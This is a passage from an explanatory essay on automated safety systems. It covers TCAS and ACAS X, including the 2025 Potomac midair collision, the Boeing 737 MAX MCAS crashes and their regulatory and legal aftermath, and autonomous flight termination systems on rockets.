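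An investigator can still find out exactly which table entry the computer used and how close the alternatives were, and engineers can test a fixed table far more systematically than they can test most learned controllers. But the table, like a learned controller, has no written condition to question. The Überlingen investigators could object to a 100-foot condition, whereas investigators of a similar accident with ACAS X would have to ask whether the engineers had penalized reversals too heavily or underestimated how often pilots disobey. Correcting either mistake would also change the commands in many situations unrelated to the accident.

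ACAS X is easier to judge than TCAS in one respect. TCAS's 35-second threshold is a compromise between preventing collisions and avoiding needless commands, but the number doesn't show how its designers weighed the two. ACAS X makes the trade-off explicit by assigning a penalty to each. A regulator who couldn't follow the computation could still ask why a needless command carries the penalty it does.

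### Washington, 29 January 2025

A regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport at night when it collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died. The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS, issued a warning about 20 seconds before the collision but no command to climb or descend.

*Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026), the presentation of the NTSB's aircraft systems group, explains that TCAS suppresses all commands when a descending aircraft is less than 900 feet above the ground, or a climbing one less than 1,100 feet. The PSA jet was below the limit, so TCAS gave it no commands. The designers had accepted this gap in protection to reduce nuisance alerts, much as the F-16's designers ranked "do not interfere" above avoiding the ground.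 Aircraft near an airport often pass close to each other without danger, and one that is about to land has little room to descend.

The Tupolev's manual had already listed the same limits in 2002. The limits also left the jet's crew with very little to do. American rules forbid pilots to manoeuvre on a warning alone, so the crew's approved response was to look for the helicopter.

In final findings adopted in January 2026, the NTSB concluded that TCAS had worked as designed but that the design left a gap. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists the limits of collision avoidance technology among several problems, along with the design of the helicopter routes, heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the controllers' workload. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the helicopter had no integrated traffic alert, and its crew, who were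 wearing night vision goggles, believed they had the jet in sight.

The investigators ran simulations to find out what would have helped. With ACAS Xa, the airliner version of ACAS X, the jet's crew would have received the warning eight seconds earlier but still no command, because ACAS Xa has the same altitude limits as TCAS. Lowering the limit for commands to 300 feet reduced the simulated risk of a near-collision by more than 90%. Giving the helicopter its own version, ACAS Xr, which is still in development, cut the risk by more than half without any change to the jet's TCAS.

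The investigators could run the 300-foot test because the altitude limit is still a number that someone chose, unlike the rest of ACAS X's decisions. The NTSB made two recommendations to the FAA about adopting ACAS Xa and two about lowering its limits. The pilots' union, ALPA, supports the move to ACAS Xa, and its *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) notes that the recommendations cover both existing and new aircraft.

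Wagner gives no matching figure for how many extra commands pilots would receive on ordinary approaches if the limit were lowered. A needless command at 400 feet could make a crew abandon a safe landing and climb into the busiest airspace around the airport. The designers set the limit to avoid such nuisance alerts, and the FAA will need to know how common they would be before it can choose a new limit.

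## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the review between them

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed 132 days apart after an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly pushed their noses down. All 346 people aboard the two aircraft died. MCAS followed fixed rules and could move part of the tail. Unlike TCAS, which tells pilots what to do, it acted by itself, and most 737 MAX pilots had never heard of it. Between the crashes, Boeing and the FAA learned what had probably brought down the first aircraft, but the rest of the fleet kept flying.

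### How MCAS moved the tail

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found early in the design that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS to counter this, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019.

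MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle with switches on the control wheel, which they call trimming. MCAS trimmed the nose down only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were fully retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold that depended on speed. Once the angle of attack fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

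Boeing originally designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. The force of air on the tail grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the stabilizer has to move about four times as far for the same effect. The extended MCAS therefore had to be able to move the stabilizer farther. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. Pilots tried the change in a simulator, and Boeing left the hazard rating for MCAS unchanged.

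One of Boeing's hazard tables continued to show the preliminary limits of MCAS's authority, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA but quotes internal documents from both at length.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches, but five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS responded to the same false reading and pushed the nose down again. The F-16's ground collision system goes into standby when its data are doubtful, but MCAS did not compare the two sensors to check for a false reading.

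### Two flights with the same fault

The first aircraft to crash had shown the fault on its previous flight, with a different Lion Air crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for the whole flight. The left and right speed and altitude readings also differed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds.

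The crew countered several of these movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then flipped two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim motor. He reconnected the motor, the problem returned almost immediately, and he disconnected it for good. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed, altitude and control-feel warnings. The NTSB does not list the automatic trimming among the things he reported. If he left it out, the engineer didn't learn about the most dangerous symptom or the action that had stopped it.

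On 29 October 2018, a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610. Its two angle-of-attack readings still differed by about 20 degrees. MCAS trimmed the nose down for 10 seconds, the crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS started again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, whether or not they knew why. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. An Indonesian diver later died while helping to recover the bodies.

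The flight data recorder survived. Indonesian investigators described the sensor disagreement and the repeated trimming in a preliminary report about a month after the crash.

### What Boeing and the FAA told pilots

On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive listing nine possible signs of a false angle-of-attack reading. If pilots saw any of them while the stabilizer was moving by itself, they were to follow the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure, which meant holding the column firmly, flipping the cutout switches, trimming by hand and leaving the switches off for the rest of the flight. Boeing had already sent airlines an almost identical list, and neither document mentioned MCAS.

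The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from its draft. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, later told the House committee that the role of MCAS in the crash was still unclear at the time, and that a name missing from their manuals might confuse pilots in an emergency. He had a point, since the earlier Lion Air crew had landed safely without knowing what MCAS was.

Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". She argued that pilots needed training and an understanding of how MCAS used the sensor, because an MCAS failure looked very different from an ordinary runaway stabilizer. The recorded data support her. A runaway motor keeps turning, whereas MCAS stopped after about 10 seconds, or as soon as a pilot used the trim switches, so a busy crew could easily believe each time that they had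 fixed the problem.

Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked, and explained that it could activate repeatedly. On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One Boeing official called MCAS "a little bit of software". Boeing was already considering a change that would let MCAS act only once, and expected to finish the work in "six weeks-ish". A union official objected that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

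### Fifteen crashes in 45 years

Six days after that meeting, the FAA estimated how many more aircraft would crash if Boeing did not fix the problem. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, a set of calculations for safety problems in aircraft already in service. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the estimate as 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, or roughly one every three years, in a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft.

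An estimate of this kind amounts to E × p from the first section, the number of emergencies multiplied by the chance that people fail to deal with them. The emergency here is a false reading that sets off MCAS. Engineers can estimate E from how often sensors fail and how much the fleet will fly, but they had far less evidence for p. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked measured data on pilots' reactions to abnormal situations, according to HSToday. In December 2018, investigators knew of two crews that had faced this failure, and one of them had crashed.

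Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents, and asked why the FAA hadn't grounded the MAX. The agency replied, according to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, that it had issued its emergency directive within about a week of the Lion Air crash. Its top safety official, Ali Bahrami, told the committee's staff that what the FAA learned about MCAS after the crash raised no serious concerns for him, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene.

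The numbers also look much less alarming over a few weeks than over 45 years. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for all 45 years, 15.4 crashes would mean about one per 14,000 aircraft-years of service. If 400 were flying that winter, they would have accumulated about 106 aircraft-years between the estimate and the second crash, which gives a predicted chance of a crash in that time of about 0.8%. If the average aircraft served for only half of the 45 years, the chance would be about 1.5%. An official who believed those figures and expected new software in the new year could think it reasonable to wait.

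The second crash makes it more likely that the estimate was much too low, although events with a 1% chance do happen. The figure for pilots' reactions is an obvious possible source of the error, because nobody had measured it.

| Date | Days after the first crash | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2018 | 9 | FAA directive to pilots |
| 10 November | 12 | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines |
| 27 November | 29 | Boeing expects a fix in about six weeks |
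| 3 December | 35 | FAA estimates 15.4 further crashes without a fix |
| 17 December | 49 | Boeing tells the FAA that its safety analysis had gaps but broke no rules |
| Early January 2019 | About 70 | FAA asks Boeing detailed questions about MCAS |
| 8 February | 102 | Date of the FAA's draft review of MCAS |
| 10 March | 132 | Second crash |

The January questions came nearly 20 months after the MAX entered service. The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports that the inspector general found FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. In its own review, the FAA concluded that an independent reviewer could not have worked out from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS functioned or affected other systems. FAA managers were still considering that review when the second aircraft crashed.

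Even so, the reviewers found the cause fairly quickly, and within a month Boeing was planning a software change to stop the repeated activations. The change took far longer to finish. A review can protect people on the next flight only if it changes something before take-off, and grounding the fleet would have done that before the software was ready. The FAA instead issued a directive that relied on pilots to respond quickly and correctly, which was much the same safeguard that had failed on Flight 610.

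By early December, the FAA knew that one bad sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly, that this had happened on two flights in a row, and that the same design was still in service. A regulator can't ground every type of aircraft after every unexplained crash, and grounding is expensive, but this crash was no longer unexplained. The eventual grounding lasted 20 months and, with the crashes, cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to The Citizen's *32 Kenyan families to receive $2.7 million each*. Stumo (2020) argued in *Statement of Michael Stumo*, Senate testimony from the bereaved families' side, that people could debate what Boeing and the FAA should have known before the first crash, but that after it "there is no excuse".

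Later reviewers criticised the method more than the people who used it. The inspector general found that the FAA had broadly followed its process, which relied heavily on engineers' judgement and on guidance the agency hadn't updated in over a decade. He recommended that the FAA record how it makes decisions such as whether to ground a fleet. A National Academies panel made 13 recommendations for improving the calculations, though the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with it, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The panel therefore assessed the method without the agency's account of the case that had prompted the review.

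### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019, shortly after Flight 302 left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right sensor's. An airliner in normal flight does not come close to that angle, so a simple check for impossible values would have rejected the reading. The captain's control column shook, the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, and a general warning light came on.

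When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this with his trim switches. Five seconds after he released them, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. He reversed all of this second movement, but the uncorrected part of the first remained. The crew discussed the cutout switches and then apparently flipped them, as the FAA's directive required.

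Switching off the stabilizer trim cutout switches stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up movements from the pilots' trim switches, which suggests the crew had turned the cutout switches back on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed down again and the nose began to drop. The flight had lasted six minutes, and all 157 people aboard died.

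The directive had told pilots to leave the switches off, and this crew seems not to have done so. But using the switches to stop MCAS also disabled the electric trim they needed to undo what it had done. The crew in Colorado faced a much milder version of this problem when they could not take back their radios without cancelling Autoland.

Even then, the FAA did not ground the MAX immediately. It completed a second risk analysis on 12 March, staff examined satellite data overnight for evidence of what had happened, and the agency grounded the fleet the next day. The inspector general concluded that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled an internal recommendation, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The planes kept flying by default while officials waited for proof, so passengers carried the risk in the meantime.

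### The pilot as the backup system

Boeing had rated a false activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, the second lowest of four grades. The grade affects how reliable the equipment must be and what procedures and training pilots need. Boeing justified this grade by assuming that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, counter the movement at once, and use the runaway stabilizer procedure if it continued.

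Boeing used a simulator to test its assumption about how pilots would respond, but it simulated only the stabilizer's movement, not the false sensor reading that caused it. Its test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings that occurred together in the real failure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. The three crews that experienced the failure each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

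The NTSB criticized the design process and said it was not judging the accident pilots. Its criticism would still apply even if investigators found that those pilots had made serious mistakes. Designers are supposed to limit the harm that human error can do, but MCAS made the danger grow when pilots responded late or only partially.

Boeing had evidence that trained pilots might respond too slowly to a false MCAS activation. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to one in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a reaction in four seconds. At a steady rate, a 10-second MCAS movement is 40% complete after four seconds, and it has finished by the time a pilot who takes 10 seconds responds. According to the House committee, Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

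One pilot's slow response doesn't show how long pilots take on average, but it was a good reason to test more pilots. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots didn't intervene. His statement doesn't answer the concern, because the test showed that a pilot could intervene and still be too late.

Someone at Boeing had also foreseen the effect of repeated activations, writing in a June 2016 email about MCAS that pilots might fight it and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Boeing nonetheless told the FAA in a December 2018 presentation that its engineers had considered repeated activations no worse than a single one. That is true if the pilot fully corrects each movement before the next. The crew of Flight 610 did so for most of six minutes and then fell behind.

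At Boeing's meeting with the American Airlines pilots, an official used the same reasoning to deny that MCAS depended on a single part, saying that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". The MAX thus relied on the pilot to back up an automatic system, the reverse of the F-16, where an automatic system backs up a pilot who may fail. Before the first crash, hardly any pilots knew they had this role.

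The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, the FAA to develop ways of testing assumptions about pilots, and cockpit systems to show crews which action to take first. The problem persists. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* describes a 2026 review of a different MAX fault, which can send smoke into the cockpit. The inspector general found that pilots' training simulators did not adequately reproduce the smoke and fumes or the engine feature that causes them.

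### Three corrections

Boeing redesigned MCAS so that several things would have to go wrong before it could endanger an aircraft. Air101 (2019) reports the first two changes below, citing testimony by the FAA's deputy administrator, Dan Elwell.

| Change | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more | One faulty sensor setting it off |
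| MCAS acts only once unless the problem has completely cleared | Repeated movements that add up or exhaust the crew |
| MCAS can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column | A single false activation that pilots can't hold |

The sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so the first change, comparing the two sensors, would alone have kept MCAS off each time. But the comparison can't show which sensor is right, so MCAS has to stay off even when the high reading is correct. Boeing accepted more missed activations in return for fewer false ones, which makes sense for a function that improves handling in rare situations and can destroy the aircraft when it acts wrongly. If both sensors fail in the same way, the comparison won't detect the fault, and the main protection becomes the limits on how often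 and how far MCAS may act.

The FAA approved the redesigned aircraft on 18 November 2020, nearly two years after Boeing predicted that a fix would take six weeks. This time the agency itself checked whether the design changes met its rules, instead of delegating that work to Boeing employees.

### What Boeing disclosed

In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS for low speeds. That same month, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In January 2017, Boeing also got the references to MCAS removed from an FAA report on the aircraft. Boeing and the FAA later defended leaving MCAS out by saying that unnecessary detail would confuse pilots.

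Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the new 737 similar to the old one, because airlines would then save on training. Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, testified that Boeing added MCAS for this purpose, to make the MAX feel like the older 737. He called the failure to tell pilots about MCAS a "huge error of omission".

Not every gap in what regulators knew proves deception. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS existed, since they approved its removal from the manual. After the first crash, both Boeing and the FAA concluded that the certification had complied with the rules, which the House committee took as evidence that the rules were inadequate. Prosecutors more narrowly accused Boeing of misleading the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the part of the FAA that evaluated the aircraft for pilots, about MCAS.

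### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but agreed not to prosecute if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including about $1.77 billion to its airline customers, $500 million to the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

Paul Cassell, a lawyer for some of the families, recounts what followed in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the Justice Department had violated the families' legal rights by not consulting them about its agreement with Boeing, but later decided he had no power to give them a remedy. In May 2024, four months after a panel blew off another MAX in flight, the department concluded that Boeing had broken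 the agreement.

Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea and asked him to dismiss the charge. The new agreement cost Boeing about $1.1 billion, made up of a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for safety, quality and compliance programmes.

O'Connor approved the dismissal in November 2025, although he believed the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) reports that the law didn't let him refuse merely because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. An appeals court turned down the families' challenge on 31 March 2026. In May the court refused to rehear it (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*),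 so the criminal case ended without a trial or a conviction.

Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the appeals court that the company "deeply regrets" the crashes, has taken extraordinary steps to improve its processes and has paid substantial compensation. He said that more than 60 families supported the agreement and dozens more did not oppose it. Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted Boeing, which would have spared it any further punishment.

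The families who appealed wanted a public trial. Cassell complained that they had never had "a meaningful opportunity to shape the negotiations" (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Paul Njoroge, whose wife, three children and mother-in-law died on Flight 302, said there would be no "meaningful accountability without a trial" (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*).

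The $444.5 million fund gives each victim's estate an equal share of about $1.28 million. Payments were about to begin in September 2026, as AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* reports. Families could also sue Boeing separately, and most of those cases settled. In one that reached a verdict, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million in August 2026 to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on Flight 302, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

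## Rockets that decide to destroy themselves

When a launch fails, the FAA can stop the rocket company from launching again until it has explained the failure and fixed whatever endangered the public. This rule is stricter than the response to the first 737 MAX crash, when the rest of the fleet kept flying while officials studied what had gone wrong.

Many rockets now carry an autonomous flight safety system, a rule-based computer that can end a flight without a person making the decision during the flight. It tracks the rocket and predicts where it would come down. If the rocket might fall on people, the computer shuts down the engines or sets off explosives that break the rocket apart. Debris still falls, but without thrust it falls in an area that planners can predict and keep clear.

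### The officer with the destruct switch

For decades, a safety officer on the ground decided whether to destroy a rocket in flight. Radars tracked the rocket, and screens showed the officer where it was and where it would land if its engines stopped. If it crossed a limit, the officer could send a radio command to receivers on board. Null, Daiker and colleagues (2019) write in *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* that officers must act "often within seconds".

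These officers had an excellent safety record. According to the National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000), no launch accident in the history of the US space programme had killed or seriously injured a member of the public or a launch site worker. The case for automation was therefore very different from the case for the F-16's collision system, which engineers built because pilots kept dying.

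Cost was a major reason for letting rockets decide when to destroy themselves. Bull and Lanzi, in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, put the average cost of using the range at about $500,000 for each attempt to launch an Atlas or Delta rocket, plus $200,000 for testing the tracking and destruct equipment. The two main US ranges together cost $731 million to run in fiscal year 1998, and launch customers paid only $128 million of that.

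The radio links were also a weakness. Radar and radio need a clear line of sight, so a rocket flying over the horizon needs another station further along its path, sometimes on a ship or an aircraft. In the 1990s, US regulators moved the destruct command to frequencies also used by powerful military radars. Bull and Lanzi report that these radars sometimes left safety officers temporarily unable to send a command, though none had been needed at those moments.

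Even without interference, the old design depended on two sets of equipment, one on the ground and one on the rocket. The ranges wanted each to work 999 times in 1,000, which means both would work about 998 times in 1,000. A system entirely on the rocket removes the risk of the ground equipment failing.

The remaining reason was reaction time, which matters most near the launch pad, where a stray rocket can endanger someone after traveling only a short distance.

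### Four seconds of delay

A few seconds may sound harmless for a rocket that is 50 kilometres up. The following invented example shows why it isn't.

The rocket is flying parallel to a coast at 1,000 metres per second and climbing at the same speed. If its engines stopped now, it would coast upward, fall back, and hit the sea after

T = [v + √(v² + 2gh)] / g

where v is the climbing speed, h the height and g the pull of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. That gives about 246 seconds. But then the engine swings round and pushes the rocket sideways, towards the coast, at 20 metres per second squared, or about 2 g. It keeps pushing until somebody ends the flight.

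During a delay of τ seconds, the rocket picks up a sideways speed of a × τ, where a is the sideways acceleration. It then keeps that speed all the way down, so the point where it will land moves sideways by

shift = a × τ × (T − τ/2)

*Mission Hazard Assessment for STARS Mission 1*, a safety study for a missile test flight, modelled delays of three and four seconds between a failure and the end of the flight. The half-second delay for a computer is an assumption.

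| Delay | Sideways movement of the rocket | Sideways movement of the impact point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 2.5 m | 2.5 km |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 14.6 km |
| 4 seconds | 160 m | 19.5 km |

After four seconds the rocket is only about two football pitches off course, but its impact point has moved nearly 20 kilometres towards the coast. The calculation ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, which would change the figures but not the pattern. The longer the rocket has left to fall (T), the further its impact point shifts.

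Planners can allow for an officer's reaction time by drawing the limit further out to sea. In the example, the officer's limit would have to be about 17 kilometres further from the coast than the computer's. The officer would have to destroy a rocket that strayed into those 17 kilometres, even if it could still have recovered, whereas the computer could wait. The F-16's automatic pull-up has the same advantage over a warning, which must come early enough for the pilot to react.

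### From tracking data to the destruct command

The onboard system first works out where the rocket is, using satellite positioning, which is accurate but vulnerable to interference, and inertial sensors, which can't be jammed but drift over time. In the design Bull and Lanzi describe, the system has its own batteries and works independently of the rocket's other equipment. The F-16 that crashed in South Korea in 2023 lacked this separation.

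The computers then throw out readings that are too old or physically impossible, compare the sensors with one another, and reject any that disagree with the main group. They use the remaining data to recalculate the impact point throughout the flight. The simple version of that calculation assumes there is no air, and Simpson warns in *Autonomous Flight Safety System* that it isn't enough for safety decisions.

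Next, the computers compare the results with limits that safety officials and the launch company agreed before the flight. Tech Briefs lists four types of rule:

| Type of rule | When it can end the flight |
|---|---|
| Threshold | A measured value is out of range, such as the rocket's heading or how fast it is turning |
| Boundary | The rocket or its impact point leaves the permitted corridor or enters a protected area |
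| Gate | The rocket or its impact point crosses a line on the map, or is on the wrong side of one |
| Green time | The system has had no valid tracking data for longer than is safe |

Green time is the shortest time in which the impact point could reach a limit, which the computer calculates when the data stop. In the example above, the impact point moved at about 4.9 kilometres per second. If the nearest limit were 25 kilometres away when the data stopped, the rocket would have about five seconds of green time. Over open ocean it could have far more.

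A single bad reading shouldn't destroy a rocket, so a timer counts up while the rocket is breaking a rule and down while it isn't. The system acts only when the count passes a set value. Suppose that value is 0.6 seconds and a rocket repeatedly spends 0.3 seconds outside its corridor, then 0.1 seconds back inside. If the timer reset to zero on each return, the system would never act. Because it counts down instead, it passes 0.6 on the third excursion.

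Several computers do all this separately, and a simple circuit counts their votes. According to Simpson, a majority or a tie is enough to destroy the rocket, so if there are two computers, either can destroy it alone. If the vote is for destruction, the circuit sends one signal to arm the explosives and then another to fire them. Before launch, all the computers have to agree that the rocket is ready.

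The tie rule reverses the F-16's ranking, in which a system in doubt does nothing. It does so because a missed activation could kill people on the ground who never agreed to the risk, while a nuisance activation destroys an expensive machine belonging to a company that accepted it.

That reasoning does not hold when people are on board. NASA (2023) calls the commercial system "fail-destruct" and warns that its designers guarded more against a failure to fire than against a mistaken firing. A mistaken firing would bypass the escape system meant to save the crew. Where a mistaken firing would directly kill the crew, NASA therefore requires the design to withstand two separate faults without firing. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) adds that the agency certifies each crewed flight separately.

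### Writing down an officer's judgement

Some of what safety officers did was hard to turn into rules. Most ranges told them to end an obviously erratic flight but let them decide what counted as one. Simpson concluded that the software had to "emulate a Range Safety officer's mind", and that nobody had yet written requirements for this.

One substitute was a moving gate, a line that advances across the map on a timetable. If the impact point is behind the line, the rocket is making too little progress. NASA tested this on SpaceX's Falcon 1 in March 2007, with the system disconnected from any explosives. The rocket failed to reach orbit, and both computers correctly issued the destruct command.

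They issued it at different times, though. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* explains that a glitch in the satellite data made one computer register the second stage's ignition too early. The gate's timetable had mistakenly been set to start at that ignition instead of at launch, so the two computers had their gates in different places. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of designer's mistake.

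Testing can catch errors like this, but it can't easily prove that none are left. NASA's goal was 99.9% reliability with 95% confidence, which would take about 3,000 consecutive flights without a failure to show through flights alone. NASA reports that one commercial partner flew the software 13 times in shadow mode, where it made decisions but had no power to carry them out, before relying on it. Even 13 perfect flights would be consistent with an error rate as high as 20%. Most launches go well, so shadow flights mainly test whether the system leaves a healthy rocket alone. To test how it handles failing rockets, the engineers had to rely largely on simulations of problems such as tumbling rockets, stages that never lit, and total loss of data at lift-off.

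Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* reports that launches with autonomous systems from Cape Canaveral need fewer people in the control room and about a dozen fewer facilities. Marzolf (2025) describes the systems as standard equipment in space launches today.

### The Electron that was flying normally

On 25 May 2017, Rocket Lab launched its first Electron rocket from New Zealand. Four minutes later, at a height of 224 kilometres, safety officials, rather than an autonomous system on board, ended the flight. They sent a command from the ground, and the rocket shut down its engines.

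According to Rocket Lab, the fault was in a piece of ground equipment, not the rocket. SpaceNews explains that this equipment turned the rocket's radio signals into tracking data for the safety officials. NBR (2017) reports that a contractor had failed to switch on forward error correction, which repairs damaged data by sending some of it redundantly. Peter Beck, Rocket Lab's chief executive, blamed "an incorrect tick box". The equipment gave a wrong position for the rocket and then briefly lost contact, so the officials followed their standard procedure for lost data and ended the flight.

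The officials shouldn't be blamed, because someone who can't see where a rocket is going has to assume that it may be heading for people. The official cause, a "data loss time out", is much the same as the green-time rule. But the case does little to support keeping a human in the loop. The officials were applying a rule that a computer could have applied, and they had worse data than a computer on the rocket would have had. Rocket Lab's own equipment was receiving good data at the time, but the data didn't reach the officials.

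An autonomous system would have avoided this error because it doesn't need the ground link, but it can still lose its own data. On NASA's first rocket test of the system, in 2006, one of the two satellite receivers lost its signal at lift-off and didn't recover it until the flight was over, while the other kept working. A healthy rocket carrying only the type of receiver that lost its signal could have used up its green time.

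Rocket Lab investigated for two months and reviewed more than 25,000 channels of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). The company had an obvious interest in finding no fault with its rocket, but the FAA oversaw the investigation (SatNews, 2017) and would review the findings before giving final authorisation for another flight (New Atlas, *Electron rocket failure caused by ground error*).

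### The Starship that didn't break up

SpaceX's Starship lifted off from Boca Chica, Texas, on its first full test flight on 20 April 2023, and the foundation of the launch pad broke apart beneath it. During the climb, the vehicle left its planned path. Its autonomous system detected this and issued the destruct command, but the vehicle stayed in one piece.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, estimated that the rocket took "nearly a minute" to explode, according to Fortune (2023). The FAA confirmed an "unexpected delay" but published no figure. *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023) reports that SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. If so, the computer correctly commanded the rocket's destruction, but the explosives failed to destroy it promptly.

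Automation saves perhaps three or four seconds of human reaction time, but the delay from the explosives was more than ten times as long, which wiped out the benefit of a fast computer. A review of the software alone would have found nothing wrong, so an investigation has to follow the decision all the way to its physical effect. Testing before the flight has to do the same, because thousands of simulated destruct commands can't show whether a charge is strong enough to break up the vehicle.

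The FAA classified the flight as a mishap and required SpaceX to investigate it under the agency's oversight. NASA and the NTSB were official observers. SpaceX finished its report in August, and on 7 September the FAA (2023) wrote to the company accepting its findings and closing the investigation. The report listed 63 corrective actions, including changes to prevent leaks and fires, a stronger launch pad, more design reviews, and further analysis and testing of the flight safety system.

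After the investigation closed, SpaceX still needed a modified licence to fly, because the original had covered only one launch. To get it, the company had to show that it had made the corrections that bore directly on public safety. The FAA could also take enforcement action if SpaceX then flew in a way that broke its commitments. SpaceNews reports that SpaceX said it had made the destruct system more reliable. Starship flew again on 18 November 2023, about seven months after the first attempt.

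This procedure gave SpaceX a strong reason to find the fault, because an unexplained failure could keep its rocket grounded. But the company investigated itself, and O'Callaghan noted that October that no official public account explained exactly how the destruct system should have worked or what had gone wrong. The FAA could judge whether the repair was adequate, but outsiders mostly had to trust its judgment.

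### Approval before launch, permission after failure

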